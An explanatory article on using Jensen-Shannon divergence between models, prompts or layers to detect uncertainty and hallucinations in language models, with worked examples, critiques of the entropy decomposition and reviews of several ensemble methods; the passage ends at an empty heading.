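# Jensen-Shannon divergence as a signal of uncertainty and hallucination in language models, and where it fails

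## What Jensen-Shannon divergence measures and which distributions are compared

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is a measure from information theory of how much two or more probability distributions differ. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches a fixed maximum when they share no possible outcomes. It is named after Johan Jensen, whose inequality guarantees that it is never negative, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. Statisticians and geneticists used JSD before anyone applied it to large language models.

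Researchers now use JSD to look for unreliable answers from large language models, including hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source given to the model does not support. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that a detector usually computes a score for the model's uncertainty and flags every answer whose score is above a chosen threshold. JSD can serve as that score. It measures disagreement, for instance between two models that answer the same question.

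### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.8, "Sydney" 0.15, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

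The next token can be the most probable one or a random draw. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the draw almost always returns the most probable token. At 1, it follows the model's own probabilities, so ten runs on the same question may yield several different answers.

An image classifier outputs one distribution over a fixed list of labels. A language model, as Kang and colleagues point out, outputs a new distribution at every step, and the possible answers are practically unlimited. Computing a divergence therefore requires first deciding whether an outcome is a token at one position in the text or a whole answer. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a method for combining several models that read images as well as text, uses whole answers. It draws ten answers from each model and has a language model group them by meaning. Each group, or meaning class, counts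 as one outcome, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same outcome. The probability of a group is the share of a model's answers that fall into it. Whether the outcomes are tokens or answers, JSD needs distributions over the same list of outcomes.

### Entropy, KL divergence and JSD

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. For a distribution P that gives outcome i the probability pᵢ,

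H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. J equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ J bits, which is the maximum for J outcomes.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. It is an awkward measure of disagreement because it is asymmetric and has no upper bound. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), D(P‖Q) is 0.531 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.737 bits. If Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P, D(P‖Q) is infinite. This happens often with ten sampled answers per model, because any meaning class missing from a model's sample gets a frequency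 of zero.

JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average instead of with each other. Write M = (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

The two forms are equal because the terms containing log M, summed over P and Q, add up to H(M), and the remaining terms equal minus the average entropy of P and Q. JSD is therefore the entropy of the averaged distribution M minus the average entropy of P and Q. Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008) start from this second form in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality this difference is never negative.

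Jianhua Lin published the general version in 1991. It takes K distributions P₁, …, P_K with weights w₁, …, w_K that are not negative and add up to one. With M = Σ wₖPₖ,

JSD = Σ wₖ D(Pₖ‖M) = H(M) − Σ wₖ H(Pₖ)

Most work on language models sets every weight to 1/K, as Yu and colleagues do.

Briët and colleagues use a coding problem to explain why the JSD compares each distribution with the weighted average M. A source emits letters and switches at random between the distributions P₁, …, P_K. An observer knows the distributions and their weights, but not which one is active, and must use a single code. A code built for some distribution Q adds Σ wₖ D(Pₖ‖Q) to the average length per letter, compared with always using the code for the active distribution. This extra length equals the JSD plus D(M‖Q), so it is smallest when Q is M, where it equals the JSD.

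### Why it is symmetric and never exceeds a fixed limit

JSD with equal weights is symmetric, because swapping P and Q leaves M unchanged and only reorders the two terms in the sum. It is also at most 1 bit. If P gives an outcome probability p, then M gives it at least p/2, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same holds for Q. Each KL term is an average of such logarithms, so neither term exceeds 1 bit, and nor does JSD, which is the average of the two. JSD equals 1 bit exactly when no outcome has positive probability under both P and Q.

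For K equally weighted distributions the same argument gives a ratio of at most K and a limit of log₂ K. The entropy form supplies another limit: H(M) cannot exceed log₂ J when there are only J outcomes, and JSD subtracts something from H(M) that is never negative. Both limits hold, hence

0 ≤ JSD ≤ log₂ min(K, J)

dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page in the documentation of a Python library for information theory, offers a picture that makes the limit easy to remember. Two urns hold coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it. JSD is the amount of information that the colour carries about which urn it was. Between two equally likely urns there is only 1 bit to learn. Among eight urns there are 3 bits, but if the balls come in just two colours, one draw cannot reveal more than 1 bit. With unequal weights there is less to learn: if the first urn is the one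 picked nine times in ten, the ceiling drops to the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), or 0.469 bits.

Yu and colleagues divide the divergence by log₂ min(K, J) to put scores from questions with different numbers of meaning classes on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum score is sometimes below 1. When three models answer a yes/no question, they can split at most two against one, so the divergence is at most 0.918 bits, even if every model is fully confident.

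### Two models and a yes/no question

Suppose two models answer the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", to which the right answer is no. The table gives three cases, with entropies and JSD in bits.

| Case | Model 1: probability of "yes" | Model 2: probability of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
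| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In case A the two models disagree with some confidence. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's own distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The JSD is the difference, 0.531 bits. If the models become more confident and assign "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the JSD rises to 0.919 bits, close to its maximum of 1. The KL divergence between them rises from 2.5 to 6.5 bits and would continue to grow without limit as the probabilities approached 1 and 0.

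In case B, both models assign equal probability to the two answers, so JSD is zero. A detector that relied on JSD alone would pass this answer, although it is no better than a coin flip. Entropy separates B from a confident answer, but the entropy of the averaged distribution is 1 bit in both A and B. To tell whether that entropy comes from uncertainty within each model or disagreement between them, one has to subtract the average entropy of the two models' distributions.

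Case C is worse because both models give 0.99 to the false answer, yet JSD is zero and entropy is only 0.08 bits. If both had given 0.99 to "no" instead, every entropy and divergence in that row would be the same, because these measures depend on how the probabilities are distributed, not on which outcome is true.

### The divergence and its square root

Papers and software also report the square root of the JSD, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. They take the root because it satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can never be shorter than the direct route, and the JSD does not. For example, the JSD between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 0.531 bits, as in case A, but the detour through (0.5, 0.5) totals only 0.294 bits, 0.147 for each half. With square roots, the direct route is 0.729 and the detour is 0.766.

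Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced this metric in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and Briët and colleagues credit them with proving that the square root of JSD between two evenly weighted distributions is a true metric. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, showed that no power of JSD above one half is a metric. His proof uses the same arrangement as the example, two mirror-image distributions with the even one halfway between them. As the outer two move close together, the JSD from each to the middle one approaches a quarter of the JSD between them. The square roots of those two quarters add up to exactly one, which is just enough to satisfy the triangle inequality. Any higher power gives a sum below one, which violates it.

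Programs differ in whether they return the divergence or the distance. The function `jensenshannon` in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. For case A it gives 0.607, whereas the distance in base 2 is 0.729 and the divergence is 0.531 bits. The function in dit returns the divergence, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag case A with SciPy's default settings but not with dit's function.

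Taking the square root of the divergence preserves the order of individual values but can change the order of averages over several tokens. For example, an answer with token divergences of 0 and 0.64 has a higher mean (0.32) than one with 0.25 and 0.25 (0.25). After taking square roots, the means are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second answer appears more uncertain.

### Between models, between prompts, between layers

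Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey, keep apart the method that produces a set of predictions and the measure that summarises them. The distinction suits JSD well, because the formula is indifferent to where its distributions come from. In practice researchers make three comparisons:

- Between models: several models answer the same question, and JSD measures how far their answer distributions differ, as in *CUSP*.
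- Between prompts: one model answers the same question in different wordings, as in *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025), which plots the JSD between reworded queries for successive layers of the model.
- Between layers: a model processes text in a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens reads a next-token distribution off an intermediate layer, for comparison with the final one.

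A JSD threshold chosen for one kind of comparison can't be used for another, because the same value, such as 0.3, means something different in each. Two models may differ because they learned from different data, while two layers of one model differ partly because the computation is unfinished at the earlier layer.

### How to grade an uncertainty score

Researchers evaluate an uncertainty score by collecting answers, labeling each one right or wrong by some rule, and comparing the scores with the labels. The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

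Suppose three right answers have JSD values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two wrong answers have values of 0.30 and 0.60. The wrong answer at 0.60 has a higher JSD than all three right ones, and the one at 0.30 has a higher JSD than two of them. The wrong answer is therefore higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we add a shared, confident mistake like the one in case C, with a JSD of zero, it ranks below all three right answers, and AUROC falls to 5/9, or 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

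AUROC also depends on what the labels represent. Yu and colleagues compute it once with wrong answers as the target and once with conflict between the models' answers. A high AUROC for conflict shows that JSD detects disagreement, which is expected because JSD measures disagreement.

Expected calibration error (ECE) instead measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and gets three right, then gives five at 0.6 and gets three right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so ECE is 0.15.

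A model can do perfectly on one of these measures and poorly on the other. If it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, it has an AUROC of 1 but a poor ECE. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 0.7, it has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. JSD is not a probability of error, so ECE applies only after JSD has been converted into a confidence.

### The hypothesis behind every use

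All of these methods assume that answers are wrong more often when the distributions disagree more. This does not follow from the definition of JSD. Okamura mentions that JSD gives upper and lower bounds on an error probability, but that is the probability of wrongly guessing which distribution a sample came from, not the probability that a model's answer is false. The assumption is a hypothesis about particular models and questions, and it can be tested by checking whether AUROC on labelled answers is clearly above 0.5. To be worth using, JSD must also achieve a higher AUROC than simpler scores on the same answers.

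There is some reason to expect disagreement between answers to indicate error. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to produce plausible false answers when they are uncertain instead of admitting it. If a model is guessing, its answer may well change with the wording of the question, and another model may guess differently. How much this helps depends on whether the models' errors are independent. If two models each get a tenth of all yes/no questions wrong, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of the questions, and about 1.2% of those shared answers are wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the first model's answer is wrong half the time, which makes disagreement a strong signal of error. If both models instead fail on the same tenth of questions, they never disagree, and 10% of their shared answers are wrong.

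*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed that runs many models on the same application, treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults. It treats disagreement as strong evidence that something is worth checking. In its first example, a wrong translation had been accepted, and nobody noticed the error until a second model, tried for cost reasons, disagreed with the baseline on one unit. A disagreement in the testbed only marks a candidate for checking, since two different outputs may both satisfy the task.

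*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also argues for using a second model. Because a model can be confidently wrong, any signal drawn only from its own distribution is limited, so the paper proposes measuring how unlikely the answer is under a different model. This measure is not JSD, but, like JSD between models, it exposes a confident error only if the second model does not share that error. In case C, the second model does share it. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that low JSD in their own score does not imply correctness, because all the models may favour the same wrong response.

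## Disagreement between several models

The simplest way to combine several models' answers to one question is to average their distributions. JSD measures how much of the average's entropy comes from disagreement between the models, and the rest comes from each model's own uncertainty. This split is mathematically exact, but researchers dispute what the two parts mean and whether either predicts a wrong answer better than their sum does.

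### Splitting the entropy of the average

Take K models with distributions P₁, …, P_K and equal weights, and let M be their average. Since JSD is the entropy of M minus the average entropy of the models, moving the average entropy to the other side gives

H(M) = (1/K) Σₖ H(Pₖ) + JSD

The JSD in this identity is also a mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose someone picks one of the K models at random and draws an answer from it. Without knowing which model was picked, the uncertainty about the answer is H(M). Learning which model it was reduces this, on average, to the average entropy of the models, and the JSD is the size of that reduction. Mutual information is symmetric, so the JSD is also the amount by which seeing the answer reduces the uncertainty about which model gave it, as with the two urns of coloured balls.

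In case A, the two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and learning which model answered would remove 0.531 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Conversely, a "yes" answer raises the probability that it came from the first model from 0.5 to 0.9. In case B, both models give "yes" a probability of 0.5, so learning which one answered removes no uncertainty, and the whole bit counts as uncertainty within the models. In case C, learning which model answered doesn't help either, because both are almost certain of the false answer.

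### Why researchers call one part epistemic

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" come from Bayesian statistics. Training data never completely settle which model is right, so a Bayesian assigns each candidate a probability, and these probabilities form the posterior distribution. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual reasoning for the entropy term. If we assume one candidate is right, we have no doubt left about the model, so any entropy in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which candidate is right, we average this entropy over the posterior. The rest of the total entropy is the mutual information. It is epistemic because it measures what we would gain by learning which candidate is right.

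Averaging over every possible neural network is impossible, so researchers train the same network five or ten times from different random starting points and treat the resulting networks, called a deep ensemble, as a sample from the posterior. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives the epistemic term for such a finite ensemble, which is exactly the JSD with equal weights.

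This interpretation fits a group of language models from different companies less well, because they were not drawn from a posterior and equal weights do not reflect how probable it is that each model is right. The labels can also be wrong. Whether Sydney is the capital of Australia has one answer, which more knowledge would supply, yet in case B the decomposition labels the entire bit aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall under either heading depending on the models and input features considered. "Within models" and "between models" are safer names for the two terms.

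### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the interpretation. They argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, among other properties, be highest when the learner knows nothing. For a yes/no question, the usual way to represent knowing nothing is to treat every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The average prediction is then 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the split assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric term and only 0.28 to the epistemic one.

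The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the candidates are certain of "yes" and the other half are certain of "no". That split still carries a good deal of information, because every candidate rules out a random outcome. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

They also object that the measure depends on the probabilities themselves as well as the gap between them. Two models that assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 have a JSD of 0.119 bits, while two that assign 0.59 and 0.99 have a JSD of 0.213 bits, though the gap is the same. Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Moving from 0.59 to 0.99 changes the odds much more than moving from 0.3 to 0.7, and someone who cares about near-certainty may want that change to count for more.

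Their third objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, however noisy the data are. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates also come from the same models, with the same incomplete information, so they can't be independent.

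Their experiments with image classifiers show the problem in practice. They trained ensembles of ten classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available images, which leaves the noise in the data unchanged. The aleatoric estimate should have risen towards its true value from below, but in three of four set-ups it began high and fell. When they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate of the deep ensembles stayed very low because the members all made similarly uninformed predictions, as in case B.

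Despite this criticism, conflict between models may be a good warning of a false answer, because a detector need not measure ignorance in the philosophical sense. But the criticism implies that uncertainty within models deserves attention too, since ignorance can end up in either term.

### Comparing the models in pairs

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) criticize the JSD for comparing each model with the average, M, as if M were the true distribution. M may match none of the candidate models. For example, if two models assign probability 1 to opposite answers, M assigns 0.5 to each. Schweighofer et al. argue that any candidate could be the right one, so every model should be compared with every other. Their epistemic term is the expected KL divergence between two models picked independently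 at random.

The average KL divergence between two independently picked models equals the JSD plus the average KL divergence from M to each model, called the reverse mutual information. In case A the JSD is 0.531 bits and the reverse term is 0.737, for a total of 1.268. This is half the KL divergence between the two models, 2.536 bits, because two independent picks land on different models half the time. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) leaves out comparisons of a model with itself, so its version of the formula gives the full 2.536 for the same pair. The paper also points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, while the JSD needs only one comparison per model.

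A more serious problem for language models is that the pairwise score is infinite whenever an answer appears in one model's sample but not in another's. A pairwise average of JSDs avoids this, and Gillis and Trappenberg's survey includes such a measure, the expected pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The pairwise KL measure did well in its first tests, in which Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) used it to separate ordinary photographs from unfamiliar or deliberately difficult ones. AUROC on unfamiliar images rose from 0.682 to 0.720 with networks that randomly switch off units at prediction time. With an ensemble of separately trained networks, it rose only from 0.717 to 0.718, and on the difficult images it fell from 0.890 to 0.880.

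A larger comparison by the same group, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), weakened the case further. It set out nine combinations of the model that predicts and the stand-in for the truth, and tested them with the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining predictions are as more of the uncertain ones are discarded. A better uncertainty measure gives a larger area under this curve (AUARC). When the ensemble's average made the prediction, the entropy of that average scored 90.2, the JSD 90.1 and the expected pairwise KL divergence 89.8, compared with 83.0 for discarding nothing. An epistemic measure performed best in only one of 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets.

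For catching errors, the entropy of the models' average prediction was at least as good as either measure of disagreement. The margins were small and the models were image classifiers with fixed labels, but experiments with language models show similar results.

### Three quantities under one name

Papers on ensembles use "JSD" for at least three different quantities. The first is the average KL divergence from each model to M, which is the generalised JSD that Lin defined and the only one of the three that satisfies the identity. The second is the average JSD over all pairs of models. The third is the average JSD between each model and M. This third version averages the distributions twice, because M is already an average of the models and the JSD between Pₖ and M compares each of them with their midpoint, (Pₖ + M)/2.

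The table gives all three in bits, for case A and for two groups of fully confident models.

| Quantity | Case A | Three models, split 2–1 | Four models, split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence to the average | 0.531 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Mean JSD over pairs of models | 0.531 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Mean JSD to the average | 0.147 | 0.280 | 0.311 |

For two models, the pairwise mean JSD and the generalised JSD are equal, which may be why papers seldom separate them. They differ for larger groups: the pairwise mean is the same for a 2–1 split and a 2–2 split, while the generalised JSD is higher for the even one. The mean JSD to the average distribution M is much smaller in every column, since M already lies between the models. In case A, adding it to the mean of the models' entropies gives 0.616 bits, far less than the 1 bit of entropy in M. A threshold of 0.3 would flag all three columns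 if applied to the pairwise mean, but only the last column if applied to the mean JSD to M.

### MUSE: choosing which models to average

Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, use JSD to choose which models to rely on. Their method, MUSE, handles yes/no questions and works as follows.

1. Each model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The share of "yes" answers is its estimated probability of "yes".
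2. To see how stable this estimate is, MUSE resamples 90% of the answers with replacement and recomputes the share, a hundred times over. The pool of predictions can thus hold many entries from one model.
3. MUSE sorts the pool by confidence, meaning distance from 0.5, and starts a subset with the most confident prediction.
4. It tries adding the next prediction and computes two numbers for the enlarged subset. The epistemic term is the mean JSD between each member and the subset's average, the smallest of the three quantities above. The aleatoric term is the mean entropy of the members.
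5. A stopping rule decides whether to keep the new prediction and go on, or to drop it and finish.
6. The output is the average probability of "yes" in the subset, either plain or with more weight on predictions of low entropy.

The two versions differ in the stopping rule. Both first fill the subset up to a minimum size, which was 20 in the main experiments. With only four models, a minimum of 20 makes sense only because resampling multiplies the entries. After that, the greedy version stops as soon as a new prediction raises the epistemic term by more than a tolerance, set at 0.04. The conservative version looks at the total score,

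U = epistemic term + β × aleatoric term

where β sets how much the second part counts. It continues only if the new prediction lowers U by a required amount. That rarely happens, because the predictions arrive in order of falling confidence and so each has at least as much entropy as the ones before it. The aleatoric term can therefore only rise or stay level, and the disagreement has to fall by more than that to keep the search going.

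Suppose three models give "Sydney is the capital" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, and the minimum size is two. The greedy version selects the first two, with an epistemic term of about 0.002. Adding the third would raise that term to 0.109, so the greedy version stops and discards the only model that was right. It returns 0.925 with an epistemic uncertainty near zero, even though the full group strongly disagreed.

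The outcome also depends on a discrepancy in the paper. The formula for the epistemic term averages the JS values unsquared, but both algorithms square them first. If "JS" in the algorithms means the Jensen-Shannon distance, which SciPy returns, squaring it gives the divergence, and the algorithms agree with the formula. This is probably the explanation, though Kruse and colleagues do not give one. If "JS" already means the divergence, squaring shrinks the jump in the example from 0.107 to about 0.015, which is below the tolerance. The third model then stays in and the answer becomes 0.683.

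Kruse and colleagues tested MUSE with Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked each model whether a proposed answer was truthful. AUROC, given here as a percentage, is the chance that a truthful answer gets a higher probability of "yes" than an untruthful one. It measures the quality of the averaged prediction, not how well JSD signals errors. For single models, the paper gets this probability either by sampling, which takes the share of "yes" in ten answers, or by likelihood, which compares the probabilities of the sentences "Answer is Yes" and "Answer is No".

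| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 32B, likelihood | 72.9 | 57.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B, sampling | 63.1 | 18.8 |
| Conservative MUSE, two Qwen models | 72.3 | 38.2 |
| Conservative MUSE, all four models | 51.0 | 40.1 |

MUSE with two models has the same AUROC as the likelihood of the best single model, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is a third lower. Its AUROC is nine points higher than that of the same model's sampled answers, but its ECE is twice as high. The fair comparison depends on the use, but MUSE's ECE of 38 is poor either way.

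The last row of the table shows that MUSE was no better than guessing with all four models in the pool. It did well only after the researchers had cut the pool to two models, and finding the best two takes labelled answers. The breakdown of selections suggests that MUSE failed with four models because it starts from the most confident predictions, which favours overconfident models. On TruthfulQA, the conservative version chose Gemma most often (64%) and the distilled Qwen least (8%), even though Gemma's AUROC by sampling was 52.1 and the distilled Qwen's was 63.1.

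Results on hospital records were similarly mixed. For predicting whether a patient would stay seven days or more, a plain mean over the models had an AUROC of 58.4 and an ECE of 3.3. Greedy MUSE had 60.5 and 35.0, and the conservative version had 61.6 and 35.1. Both versions therefore improved ranking by two to three points, but their calibration error was about ten times as high. For predicting deaths in hospital, greedy MUSE and the plain mean were nearly equal. MUSE did better on heart attacks, where a group of three models scored 65.8, compared with 57.4 with simple averaging. On high blood lipids, MUSE scored 33.2, which was worse than each of its four models alone.

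Kruse and colleagues score predictions by uncertainty itself in only one experiment, which compares the total U with the averaged probability of "yes" as a predictor of whether the label was correct. On the three hospital tasks, U had AUROCs of 0.510, 0.501 and 0.526, against 0.580, 0.575 and 0.560 for the probability. U's scores are close to chance, as one would expect if the selection step had already removed most of the disagreement.

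### The same split over meanings

MUSE needs yes/no answers. For free text, researchers first group the answers into meaning classes, then apply the identity to the shares of each class. A single model's entropy over these classes is called semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. With several models, their average semantic entropy replaces the within-model term.

Code is a convenient setting because one can run a program to see what it does. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) put two programs in the same class if they produce identical outputs on a set of test inputs. Their score, Ensemble Semantic Entropy, is the entropy of the models' average distribution over these classes. They show that it equals the models' mean semantic entropy plus the JSD. When a model's probabilities are not accessible,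 a variant uses the share of sampled programs in each class.

The paper's motivating example is a problem that requires reading a list backwards until certain numbers have appeared. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but made the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B wrote two programs with a different mistake. If those two programs behave alike, GLM4-9B's semantic entropy is also zero, and only comparing the two models reveals a problem. The averaged distribution then gives 0.5 to each behaviour and has an entropy of 1 bit, all of which is JSD.

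Programs sampled from a single model often share the same error. Wei and colleagues drew six programs for each easy problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and looked at the problems where at least three were incorrect. At least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems when all six came from GLM4-9B, and in 49% when they all came from Qwen3-8B. When each model supplied three programs, the figure was 6%, because five programs could then share a wrong behaviour only if both models made the same mistake.

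In the main experiments, Ensemble Semantic Entropy tracked correctness more closely than the semantic entropy of one model. Wei and colleagues report a 53.4% improvement in prediction accuracy when the system must keep the rate of wrongly accepted programs very low. They also built a cascade that runs small models first and larger ones only if the entropy is high. The cascade matched the performance of drawing many samples from one model with 64.9% less computation.

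This evidence supports the sum of the two terms, not JSD alone. The choice of tasks helps explain why the sum works. Wei and colleagues include only problems with a single correct behaviour, so a model that wavers between two behaviours lacks knowledge, whatever textbooks call that term. Both terms therefore indicate error, and there is little reason to drop either.

Collaborative Entropy, from the paper *CoE*, adds the same two quantities: the semantic entropy within each model and the divergence of each model from the group's average. The score is zero when all the models give the same single meaning with certainty. If each model is certain but they disagree, the entropies are zero but the divergence is not, so making each model more certain can't bring the score to zero. With KL divergence and equal weights, the sum would be the entropy of the average distribution. On the question sets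 TriviaQA and SQuAD, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *CoE* reports better results than scores based on entropy or divergence alone, and larger gains as more models are added.

*CUSP*, Yu and colleagues' method for models that read images and text, reports both the entropy of the average, which they call collective uncertainty, and the JSD. They divide each by its own maximum, after which the identity relating them no longer holds. They give every model the same weight because low entropy shows only that a model is consistent. Weighting models by low entropy, as MUSE's weighted variant does, risks giving more influence to overconfident models.

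Yu and colleagues compared JSD with collective uncertainty on 600 questions from two sets of image-based problems. They tested every possible trio of models within three pools: eight small models, six large open ones and six commercial ones. Collective uncertainty predicted wrong answers best for the small models (AUROC 0.764) and the large open models (0.906), while JSD did best for the commercial models (0.819).

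It is not obvious why the order flips for commercial models. These models may repeat themselves more when sampled, partly because some of their interfaces do not accept a temperature setting. If each model's ten answers are nearly identical, the within-model term carries little information, leaving disagreement between models as the remaining signal.

Group size had a clearer effect. As Yu and colleagues increased the group from two small models to eight, the AUROC of collective uncertainty rose from 0.757 to 0.840, while JSD's fell from 0.709 to 0.588. They consider this unsurprising because JSD detects conflict between models, not error. A likely reason is that at least one of eight weak models nearly always disagrees with the majority, which makes disagreement a weaker sign that the majority is wrong. For detecting questions on which the models' top answers differ, JSD scored between 0.874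 and 0.982 across the three pools.

*CUSP* was also tried on a small multi-agent system, in which a text-only model directs three image-reading models through three rounds of questions about a picture, then chooses an answer. The system answered 63 of 100 questions correctly. When each measure was taken at its highest value over the three rounds, collective uncertainty ranked the failures with an AUROC of 0.619, JSD with 0.599, and the average entropy within the models with 0.590. With 37 failures and 63 successes, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.06, so the experiment can't separate the three measures. The results do suggest that uncertainty among the image readers is at most a weak guide to the whole system's errors.

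Measuring disagreement between models depends on grouping their answers correctly by meaning, because a judge that splits one meaning into two creates false disagreement. It depends equally on the models not making the same errors.

### What happens as models grow

If bigger models agree more, disagreement becomes a weaker signal just as these models come into wider use. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how fast this happens in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They use loss, the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. Some loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable, but a better model could remove the rest.

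They divide the removable error of an average member into two parts. The first, which they call the spread, is the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss. It is visible as disagreement. The second is the removable loss that the pooled prediction still has, which is invisible because it includes the errors that all members share. The main results use geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The spread is then the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to each member, so it depends only on the members' predictions. They also computed the JSD, under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), and it followed a similar trend.

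Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the models' average entropy includes any ignorance they share. The JSD subtracts this average, so it does not equal the true epistemic uncertainty, even when the models are well calibrated.

Across 72 comparisons between public models on web text from August 2026, the spread between models fell with model size N as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.12 and 0.20. The invisible error, which does not show up as disagreement, fell faster in every model family. For pairs of Qwen models, the exponents were 0.118 for the spread and 0.276 for the invisible error, so a tenfold increase in size would cut the spread by about 24% and the invisible error by about 47%. As models grow, a larger share of their remaining error is therefore visible as disagreement.

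The typical JSD between models in an ensemble drops as the models get larger, so a threshold set on small models will probably flag too few outputs from large ones. If errors fall faster than JSD, the lower JSD doesn't necessarily mean that the method is becoming less effective.

The size of the visible share is less certain than its direction. Computing it requires an estimate of the unavoidable loss of natural text, which nobody knows exactly, and with some estimates the share hardly rises. The spread itself does not depend on that estimate. The work also concerns next-token prediction in ordinary text. Linking its results to false statements in answers is an assumption, because a model can have a high loss from word choice without saying anything untrue.

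Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute. Training one model and letting copies diverge near the end takes less, but the copies disagree less than independent models would. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread that independent models would have. By extrapolation, copies that separate with a tenth of the training left lose about 82%. Copies that differ only in small add-on sets of weights (LoRA adapters) had two to four times less spread than fully trained copies from the same late checkpoint. Two products fine-tuned from one base model may therefore show a low JSD mostly because they share that base.

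## Disagreement of one model with itself when the prompt changes

A single model can supply the distributions for a JSD if it answers the same question under different prompts. If the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should favour "Canberra" whether the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" or "Which city is Australia's capital?". A high JSD between the two answer distributions would suggest that the model is guessing.

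Comparing a model's answers to reworded prompts is useful when only one model is available. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer can repeat it under every wording, so the comparison can miss the error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports high confidence on incorrect answers to two sets of factual questions.

### The procedure

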